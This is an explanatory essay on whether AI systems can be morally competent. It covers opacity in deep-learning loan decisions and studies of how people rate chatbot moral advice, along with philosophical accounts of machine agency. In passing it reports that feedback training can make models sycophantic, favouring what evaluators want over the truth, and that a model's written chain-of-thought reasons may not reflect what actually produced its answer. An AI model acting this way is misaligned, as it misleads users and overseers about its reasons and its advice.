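# Attributing moral competence to AI agents and the limits of explaining deep learning decisions

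## What moral competence, opacity and justification mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that people used to make themselves and had to justify when asked. Banks score loan applicants with deep learning models, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People ask chatbots what they ought to do, and many treat the answers as moral judgement. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they are right to do so, and about what a bank owes an applicant when nobody can follow how its model works. Both disagreements depend on whether anyone can tell if the reasons given for an output are the ones that produced it.

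Two invented cases illustrate these terms. In the first, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. A model takes in her income, her debts, her years in her job and a few hundred other facts, and produces a number. The number falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank turns her down. She is the *person affected*, someone about whom an institution makes a decision. In the second, a hospital committee has one donated kidney and two suitable patients. A member of the committee describes both patients to a chatbot. The chatbot recommends the younger one and gives these reasons: she has more years to gain, she has waited longer, and the other patient's heart disease makes the operation riskier. The committee would have chosen her too, for the same reasons.

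### Performance and competence

The kidney recommendation is an example of good *moral performance*, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever process produced them. *Moral competence* also requires producing those outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test for moral competence, told the university news service UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Kant made a similar point with a shopkeeper who charges a child the fair price only because a reputation for honesty brings in customers.

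These considerations are *morally relevant features*, facts about a case that count for or against an action. They include a patient's time on the waiting list but not the patient's surname. Relevance also depends on context. According to UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, while deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. One good answer is therefore not enough to show competence. A competent system's recommendation should be open to change if the waiting times change, and should stay the same if the surnames change. A chatbot that followed a slant in the committee member's wording would have given the same correct answer this time, but a wrong one if the slant were reversed. For this reason, May and his co-authors regard competence as probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at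 scale.

Some definitions of moral competence leave out the "because". Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which Kant's shopkeeper would satisfy. But they criticise existing tests for concentrating on verdicts at the expense of reasoning, so what they want to measure is closer to May's notion than their definition is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to reach judgements that suit the context. They trace the contrast between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it on a given occasion. We often attribute people's good performance to competence,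 but Freire and colleagues think this inference is unsafe for language models, partly because a model may be reproducing moral argument from its training text (the "facsimile problem").

Moral competence has two parts, and a system can have one without the other. *Analytical competence* is recognising and understanding moral reasons, and *practical competence* is being disposed to act on them. A system could name every consideration that bears on who should get the kidney and still allocate organs by some other rule if it controlled the waiting list. *Moral agency* is the capacity to act for moral reasons, and philosophers usually think that responsibility requires it. The committee can ask the chatbot for analytical help without assuming the chatbot could be blamed for a bad allocation.

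In *Learning How to Behave*, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz propose five elements of moral competence for robots. Two are constituents (a set of moral norms and a moral vocabulary) and three are activities (moral judgement, moral action and moral communication). All three activities depend on the norms, which a robot would have to learn because they are too many and too tied to context for anyone to program in advance. The vocabulary serves mainly for communication, which includes expressing judgements about other people's violations and explaining one's own in order to justify them, apologise or promise to do better.

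That last element connects moral competence with the refused loan. If moral competence includes giving reasons for what one did, then a system that gives reasons unconnected with its conduct lacks part of that competence, however fluent its answers are. An applicant who asks her bank why it refused her loan is asking for the same kind of communication, and the bank may have no explanation to give her.

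### Explanation and justification

Someone who asks why a decision was made may want an explanation or a justification. An *explanation* is an account of what caused an output. A *justification* is an account of why a decision was right or permissible, given to someone who can question it. If engineers established that the model refused the woman a loan because of her postcode, which in her city is a close guide to ethnicity, the bank could explain the refusal but not justify it. If instead nobody could trace what the model did, but a loan officer went through her accounts and found that she could never have met the repayments, the officer could defend a refusal. Writers about opaque models disagree about whether that defends the refusal the bank actually made or only one it could have made.

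In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) describe a loan applicant whose bank replies that the algorithm put out a "no". They compare this reply to telling a child "because I said so", since it appeals to authority and gives no insight into how the result came about. They argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and let the hearer act in a more informed way, but need only be approximately true. Approximate truth is a sensible standard for everyday talk, where a complete causal account would be useless. It is riskier for a refused loan, because the applicant cannot check how close the explanation is to the truth.

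Many of the explanations applicants could receive are approximate in this way. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced by a separate method after an opaque model has given its output. One form is *feature attribution*, which rates how much each input contributed to the output ("your debts contributed most"). Another is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have led to a different output ("with £4,000 more income you would have got the loan"). *Faithfulness* is how closely a stated explanation matches what actually produced the output, and the term applies equally to the reasons a chatbot writes about a kidney.

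### How a network turns inputs into an output

To see why faithful reasons are hard to come by, it helps to follow the arithmetic. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones, the neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe a neuron as a weighted sum of inputs, plus a constant (the bias), passed through an activation function σ:

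output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a bank uses a toy model with one neuron and two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant's income is 0.3 and her debt is 0.8. The weight on income is 2, the weight on debt is −1.5 and the bias is 0.2, so the sum is 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.4. The logistic function, a common activation function, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and converts −0.4 to about 0.40. If the bank reads this as the chance of repayment and lends at 0.5 or above, it refuses her.

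A learning algorithm, not anyone at the bank, set those weights. Engineers started with more or less arbitrary values and showed the model past applicants, each labelled 1 for repaid or 0 for defaulted. A loss function measures how far each output is from its label, for instance by squaring the difference. If a past applicant with the same figures repaid, the loss on that record is (1 − 0.40)², or 0.36. The algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, works out which small change in each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. The engineers then test the model on records they had held back. No step tests whether debt, or anything else, is a fair reason to turn someone down. Training adjusts the weights to fit the records, so if the records reflect years of unfair lending, a model that fits them well will continue it.

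In the toy model, income counts for the applicant, debt counts against her, and we can see from the weights by how much. We can't read the weights of a deep network this way, because it has at least two "hidden" layers of neurons between the inputs and the output. The applicant's income goes into hundreds of neurons at once, each of which combines it with her debts and all the other inputs, and the next layer combines the results again. A weight in the middle of the network sets how strongly one of these combinations affects another, which doesn't correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise. Since activation functions are not straight lines, the same rise in income may also help one applicant and hurt another, so no single number gives the effect of income.

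An engineer with full access could still write out every multiplication that led to the refusal. That causal record would be complete, but it would contain no reasons, because a reason is something one person can put forward and another can dispute. To get from the record to a reason, someone would first have to solve the technical problem of translating millions of numbers into features such as debt or postcode. They would then have to show that the features the model relied on were good grounds for refusing, which is not a technical problem.

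Knowing how the weights changed during training does not help much either. Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, from *learning opacity*, not understanding how training produced that function. Even designers who can watch all of training face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl attribute it to properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature: the outcome is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each update feeds into the next. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

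Researchers have made some progress on the translation problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as a dense web of connections "that no human can easily decipher", and reports on models trained to have far fewer connections. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, neurons in such models often match natural concepts and have a small number of connections that people can follow. The models lose some capability, and keeping them readable remains difficult beyond tens of millions of active weights, while ordinary language models have billions.

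### Where a chatbot's reasons come from

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, engineers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 when the probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

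After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet good at giving advice, so developers train it further on feedback. In the best-known method, people compare answers and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* links this training to outputs that align better with human values, especially morality, but also to sycophancy, the tendency to produce what appeals to evaluators at the expense of the truth. This feedback rewards moral performance. It may well make the model somewhat sensitive to waiting times and survival odds, since careful raters will tend to prefer answers that take them into account, but it may also make the model sensitive to what a rater seems to want.

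Many models now write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of tests for moral reasoning, treats these traces as a chance to study how models reach decisions as well as what they decide, but calls them only "partially transparent". That caution is right, because the chatbot generated its remarks about the kidney one token at a time, just as it generated the recommendation, and they are not a direct reading of the model's internal workings. Each token depends on the text before it, so reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes first. Even then, it may leave out what decided the answer. The chatbot's reasons could be a fine justification for giving the younger patient the kidney and still be a false explanation of why the chatbot recommended her.

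### Kinds of opacity

A model is *opaque* when people cannot know or follow how it reached its output. Discussions of the sources of opacity usually start from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the opacity that machine learning algorithms produce at scale. The distinction matters in practice because each source needs a different remedy. A court could end the secrecy by ordering the bank to hand over its model, and an expert adviser could make up for the applicant's lack of training. Neither step would remove the opacity that comes from the model's scale and form, because the bank's own engineers face it too.

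Lack of skill and scale are less distinct than the list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that someone may be competent to understand a system in principle but unable to in practice because it has too many nodes and weights to go through.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge about a system and whether they could get it. Opacity is *shallow* when the person affected does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. A bank exercises power over an applicant when it tells her only that "the system has decided" although it could look up why. Opacity is *standard* when the experts do not know either, as with black-box machine learning. It is *deep* when no expert could remove it, even with the best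 efforts. Müller argues for deep opacity using the example of privacy. Nobody can establish everything that a dataset might reveal, because that depends on future methods of analysis and on other datasets that someone may combine with it. So a person who consents to the use of her data cannot be fully informed about what she is agreeing to.

Shallow opacity is close to Burrell's secrecy, and standard opacity is close to her opacity of scale. Deep opacity has no real counterpart in her list, and it concerns the data more than the model. For the refused loan, the pressing question is whether the opacity is shallow or standard, that is, whether the bank is unwilling to explain its decision or unable to. The applicant cannot tell from outside, since the bank may send the same letter in either case.

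People live contentedly with many machines they do not understand, so their worry about opacity needs explaining. Müller attributes it to our practice of explaining and justifying what we do, especially our decisions. Someone who asks why a system rejected her credit-card application wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just causes, partly because the real grounds may have been unfair. This seems right for decisions about people, but it is less convincing as an account of opacity in general. The researchers Stein and Raidl have in mind want to understand training in order to debug networks and make them learn more efficiently, not to obtain a justification.

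Müller adds that nobody is asking for complete transparency. People demand only a degree of justification, more in courtrooms and safety-critical work and less elsewhere, and humans do not meet that demand especially well themselves. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) wrote that explainable AI does not mean expecting a system to explain its own reasoning, which would require far more moral autonomy than we currently attribute to AI. He repeats this in the 2025 chapter and says the aim is to let the people who use a system explain the decisions they based on it. On that view, the bank owes the applicant an explanation, and the hospital committee owes one to the patient who did not get the kidney, if the patient asks. Passing on the chatbot's reasons would be enough only if the committee had weighed them and was ready to defend them as its own.

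## Why people credit AI systems with moral judgement

The hospital committee could read the chatbot's recommendation and its stated reasons, but could not see the process that produced them. Many people in that position come to think the system can tell right from wrong. Millions now take moral questions to chatbots, according to *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, by the psychologist DeSteno (2026). Researchers have studied what leads people to trust the answers and how highly they rate them, mostly by asking participants to compare a model's moral writing with a person's.

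### What prompts the ascription

People infer minds from behaviour on very little evidence. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving triangles and circles, they described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues review a common evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator did little harm, but failing to recognise a real predator could be fatal. People also infer minds in computers. Users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy because of fairly superficial cues in its replies.

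Language models supply much better cues. Until recently, only people could produce long, original text that suited the situation, so such text was good evidence of a mind. Descartes thought it was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire and colleagues propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for perceiving a mind in text that resembles a thinking person's but is not enough evidence of one. The term is based on pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. People may perceive a mind even when they know that a program wrote the text. Moral advice seems especially likely to have this effect, because so much of it consists of reasons. A person would say "She has waited longer" after weighing two patients' claims, and readers are not used to imagining that the sentence could be produced any other way.

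A chatbot also looks impartial because it has no friends to favour and no career to protect. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, describe the hope that artificial moral advisors could be free of personal prejudice and cognitive bias, and so more consistent than human ones. But a chatbot with no personal stake can still be biased, and one trained on human approval may lean towards what the user already thinks.

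Liew and colleagues also surveyed 758 people about the human-like qualities of language models. The respondents read moral dilemmas of the kind young adults face, imagined asking a chatbot for advice, and rated language models on several scales. Those who found the models more human-like or more alive also saw more agency in them, meaning autonomy and the ability to act on intentions. People who saw more agency rated the models as more moral. Models rated as more likeable or intelligent were also rated as more moral, but neither quality had a significant link to agency. It seems that people can come to trust a chatbot's morals by treating it like a person, or just by finding it clever and pleasant. However, the conversations were imaginary, and because the survey is correlational, the influence may also run the other way, with people who already trust a chatbot's advice coming to see it as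 more alive.

People apparently credit AI systems with moral competence even without a human-like body. In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a model trained to answer them, through either a human-like robot or a web page. They rated both versions as highly morally competent and trustworthy, although they hesitated to rely on such systems in future. Neither version justified its verdicts, which makes the high scores more surprising. *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants, reports that people accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human advisor. Fluent reasons may therefore affect how good an answer looks more than whether people follow it.

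Some people credit AI systems with moral judgement more readily than others. DeSteno describes a series of studies, led by Helen Zheng and Liane Young, in which people with stronger religious belief or engagement were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority and sought moral guidance from them more often. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for how much people seek moral advice from any source, so it does not merely reflect religious people asking more moral questions. People who believe in God were also more likely to treat what a chatbot told them as divinely sanctioned knowledge.

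DeSteno writes that the reason remains unclear, though he mentions AI's appearance of omniscience and objectivity. The habit of detecting minds may also contribute to both. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed an overactive tendency to detect agents as one origin of religion. Freire and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Spatola and others in which people's animistic beliefs affected how they interpreted scenes of humans with robots. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on moral authority.

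### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version, in which the judge tries to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's. On some definitions, a machine that the judge could not identify would count as morally intelligent. But they noted that the judge could identify a machine because it answered better than people do. So they also proposed a comparative test, in which the judge compares how moral the answers are instead of guessing which came from the machine. The machine passes if the judge rates its answers at least as highly as the human's.

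Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test on a language model, apparently for the first time. They used ten short scenarios, of which five described moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight students on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or was not wrong, and two raters picked the best answer for each scenario. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 and kept its first answer to each. They asked the model to be brief and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". Unlike a full Turing test, the study did not include a conversation.

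The final sample was 286 American adults, recruited to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first compared the two answers in each pair on ten qualities without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that it might have. Over the ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4's answer as more intelligent about three more times than the student's, agreed with it about two more times, and judged its author more virtuous about one more time. GPT-4 was also chosen more often for fairness, trustworthiness and rationality, and tied with the student on compassion. By the standard of Allen et al., GPT-4 passed the comparative test.

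The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that it would pass, and suggest that the perceived quality of its answers may have revealed which were its own. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the others.

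The answers about the robbery show how much of the difference could be a matter of style. The student wrote that the act was wrong because the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 wrote of a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both reach the same verdict on much the same grounds, but GPT-4 sounds more educated. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, makes this argument about the whole experiment. Selecting the best student answers gave the human side some advantage, but a few sentences from an undergraduate about an armed robbery are still easy to outdo.

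### Comparison with an expert

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies that Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues published in 2025. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Participants could often tell which text came from the machine. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its advantage.

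In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers casually evaluating a situation are more reliable than the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah. A reader in a hurry may resist an answer because it took long thought to reach. Marcus's objection seems strong against calling GPT-4o the better ethicist, but weaker against the narrower claim that people prefer its advice.

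Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly answer Marcus by also asking people with relevant training. Their pilot study at the Wharton School used twenty of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen his answers. They note that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in Dillion's study. They gave GPT-4 one example of Appiah's writing style to imitate. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded.

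Judges who rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source found GPT-4's and Appiah's equally useful. Judges who saw both together preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. The preference was clearest among the people recruited online (59.6%). The experts chose GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of cases and the MBA students in 51.3%, and neither figure differs reliably from an even split. Only 11 experts took part in that comparison, too few to show that experts prefer GPT-4's advice. But if only careless readers liked GPT-4's advice, one would expect the experts to clearly prefer Appiah's, and they did not.

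According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah told the Wharton researchers that the result came from the model's persuasiveness and the "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, agrees. He had already told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, since a persuasive writer can also convince readers that the advice is good.

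### When people know or suspect that a machine wrote it

The main Wharton experiment, with 642 people recruited online, tested how much the source matters. Each participant considered five dilemmas from the same columns under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What the researchers asked | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
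| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

Most people did not want a machine's advice in advance, but participants chose it nearly half the time once they could read it. Meincke and colleagues interpret the increase as people overcoming their aversion when they saw evidence of quality, but acknowledge that the question also changed between the first row and the second. Someone can find a chatbot's written answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person, so part of the 19-point rise may come from the wording. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people favoured AI less after reading the advice. These tended to be less emotional cases, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, in which Appiah had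 given clear instructions and GPT-4 was more abstract.

The second and third rows make a cleaner comparison because only the labels differ. Naming the sources lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points, even though the text was identical. The drop is real but small compared with the reluctance people expressed in advance.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied the same issue in *A moral Turing test* by asking what readers believed. Qian works at Google DeepMind. The researchers collected yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications on 60 scenarios, from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge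 to stop the trolley. Another 230 people, most of them in Britain, then read about 46 answers each. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, with a small bonus for being right, and reported whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

Readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They agreed more with the human answers on scenarios without moral content and more with the AI's on the personal dilemmas, though the latter difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may value deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. A simpler possibility is that readers agreed with the newer model's verdicts more than they admired its arguments, since it was less willing than people were to endorse harming one person to save several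 in these cases, and readers tended to reject such harm too.

The preference reversed when the researchers sorted the answers by who participants *thought* had written them. In all three kinds of scenario, people agreed less with the answers they attributed to AI, whatever the true source. The researchers also had a model rewrite some of the AI answers to be shorter and contain typing errors. This made them harder to identify as AI-written, but people still agreed less with whatever they took to be machine-written. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to people favouring their own group, in this case humans. They describe people as preferring AI answers to hard dilemmas while denying that AI wrote them.

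However, the experiment cannot show that belief about the source caused the disagreement, because participants formed those beliefs themselves. Someone who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine must have written it. The Wharton comparison avoids this problem because the researchers decided at random who saw the labels, and they also found a penalty. Believing that a machine wrote an answer therefore probably causes some of the disagreement, though perhaps less than Garcia's figures suggest.

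### Aversion to machine decisions

Before chatbots were common, the best-known finding in this area was that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (who later worked with Dillion) reported it in a 2018 paper, which Garcia and colleagues cite for the idea that people do not see AI as a moral agent. *Hiding Behind Machines* adds, from the same research, that people were more willing to accept such decisions in medicine and the military when they perceived the machine as having a mind. That fits the survey by Liew and colleagues. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* also reports that prompting people to see a mind in an AI made them somewhat more likely to hold it morally responsible.

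This aversion is compatible with the high ratings in blind tests, because a person can think an AI's moral answer is better without wanting the AI to make the decision. Bigman and Gray studied who people think should decide, while participants in the blind tests judged which of two texts was better. Aharoni's participants held both attitudes. They rated GPT-4's answers above the students', but after learning that a computer had written half of what they read, they were still rather unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice (2.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5). They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

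Part of the aversion comes from the kind of moral reasoning people expect from a machine. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people expect AI to be more utilitarian (more inclined to judge an act by its total consequences) and trust it less for that. This expectation may be out of date, since neither model Garcia and colleagues tested was more utilitarian than the human participants. Readers still took words such as "save" and "lives" as signs of a machine.

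People who say they distrust a machine may still be influenced by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones. But they tended to shift their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties and rules rather than consequences. So a member of the hospital committee who would never let a chatbot allocate a kidney could still change their mind about who should get the kidney after reading the chatbot's recommendation.

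### What a high rating measures

The blind tests all measure how answers look to readers, which is indirect evidence even of moral performance, because an answer can please readers without being morally appropriate. Text that stays close to what Appiah calls the "cultural average" will tend to please a sample of the public whether or not average opinion is right. A panel of experts reduces this problem, but experts also disagree about ethics and can be swayed by good prose.

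The ratings are even weaker evidence of competence. A chatbot that followed the slant of the committee member's question could write the same paragraph as one that responded to the waiting times, and the participants in these experiments would have had no basis for rating the two differently. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They note that it could draw the usual distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths, who "know the words but not the music", can do so too.

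None of this is evidence against competence either. A system that did respond to morally relevant features would presumably write answers that people liked, and failing the original Turing test would show only that it did not write like an undergraduate. To tell the two chatbots apart, researchers would have to test the models themselves instead of asking people to rate their answers. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now well behind the best models. Current models might well score higher, but repeating the ratings with them would not distinguish the two chatbots, because the raters would still be judging a text without knowing what had produced it.

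## The view that AI systems can be morally competent

Philosophers who argue that AI systems can be morally competent focus on what competence consists of, and rely little on high ratings from readers. Most of them try to show that a system could be competent without being conscious, but they disagree about what competence does require. Some ask only that the system behave in certain ways, while others want it to understand moral reasons and act on them.

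### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) give an influential early account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the choice of features used to describe it. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

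Suppose a bank's loan system answers applications as they arrive, reviews old accounts every night without a prompt, and retrains itself each month on new repayment records. A loan officer who sees only the data and the decisions can describe it as meeting all three conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An engineer reading the code sees a timer and a fixed procedure for adjusting weights, and at that level the system doesn't look autonomous or adaptable. On this method, neither is mistaken, because neither level of description is the only correct one.

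Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on what observers can measure. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For the loan system, the threshold might be a maximum gap in refusal rates between ethnic groups with similar finances. They call this "mind-less morality" and see it as an advantage that nobody has to settle whether the system has free will or mental states. They also separate agency from responsibility, so a system can do evil without being to blame for it.

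A threshold of this kind measures moral performance, so Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers fairly only because it is good for business, would pass. The account gives a reason to assess what machines do in moral terms, but it omits the requirement that a morally competent agent act for moral reasons. In her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler calls the account "revisionist" because it alters the concept of moral agency so that computers fit, and anyone who does that has to explain why the concept needed altering. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) instead uses the same method, levels of abstraction, to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

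Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* brings beliefs and desires back in, but still does not depend on what a system is made of. *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We might say that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer. His *Precis of the intentional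 stance* (1988) calls any such thing an intentional system "whatever its innards".

Dennett applies the intentional strategy to a thermostat, and many readers will think this shows that the strategy attributes beliefs too widely. His requirement that the strategy predict behavior "voluminously" weakens this objection a little, because attributing a "belief" about the room to a thermostat lets us predict only one thing, which we could predict just as well by looking at its wiring.

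The intentional stance is more useful for the chatbot that recommended the younger patient for the kidney. We could suppose that it wants a fair allocation, or that it wants to please the committee member who asked. These suppositions predict different answers when the waiting times or the slant of the question change. On Dennett's view, whichever predicts better over many such cases tells us what the chatbot believes and wants. People can therefore investigate the "because" in moral competence from outside. But Semler argues in her thesis that existing AI systems lack mental states even by interpretive standards like Dennett's.

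### Semler's case for agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a machine could be a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the hurt of pain. She takes four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that each can exist without feeling. She grants that a moral agent needs "access" consciousness, which means only that information is available to the agent's memory and reasoning.

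Semler begins with *action*. On the standard theory, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Desire is harder, because some theories tie it to pleasure. She replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect and so can't be the desire itself. Many desires, such as wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard, also seem to involve no feeling.

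The second capacity is having *moral concepts*, which toddlers lack although they can act. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to apply it accurately and combine it freely with others. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind person with a device for reading light frequencies would miss the connections between colours and moods. Semler thinks this demands too much. The blind person can learn that blue calms people, and why, and it would be odd to deny that she has the concept of blue at all. Similarly, an agent that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad.

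*Responsiveness to moral reasons* has three parts. Semler imagines a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would not. The man has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and let that reason control what he does. That control requires that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Of the four capacities, this is the closest to moral competence as defined here. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, but points out that they also act on reasons they do not feel at the time, and that strong feelings sometimes lead them to the wrong choice.

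### Whether moral understanding needs feeling

The fourth capacity, *moral understanding*, is the most disputed. It takes more than following moral rules, since someone could follow them perfectly without seeing why they are right. Semler describes it using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, give the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar new cases. These are all reasoning abilities, and none obviously requires feeling.

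One objection is that understanding also requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola contrasts psychopaths, who can represent other people's feelings but do not share them, with autistic people, who share feelings but find them harder to represent. Since it is psychopaths' moral agency that is in doubt, she concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings rather than representing them. The comparison also supports other conclusions. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents, or that their trouble may come from poor rational control of their conduct.

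Semler also argues that first-hand experience contributes less to understanding than we tend to think. Someone who is sometimes sad does not thereby know what depression is like. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee, and we can see that making an octopus suffer is wrong even if we have no idea what its suffering is like.

These examples show that a person can understand a harm without having suffered it. But everyone in them has suffered something, and Véliz claims that some basic sense of pleasure and pain is both necessary and enough. Semler acknowledges that her examples do not rule this out. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so she calls her claim partly speculative. Her last case is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. It has hurt someone,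 can explain why that was wrong, and may offer compensation. She doubts that its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. However, the zombie has all of Hills's abilities by stipulation, so the case will not persuade anyone who thinks understanding involves more than those abilities.

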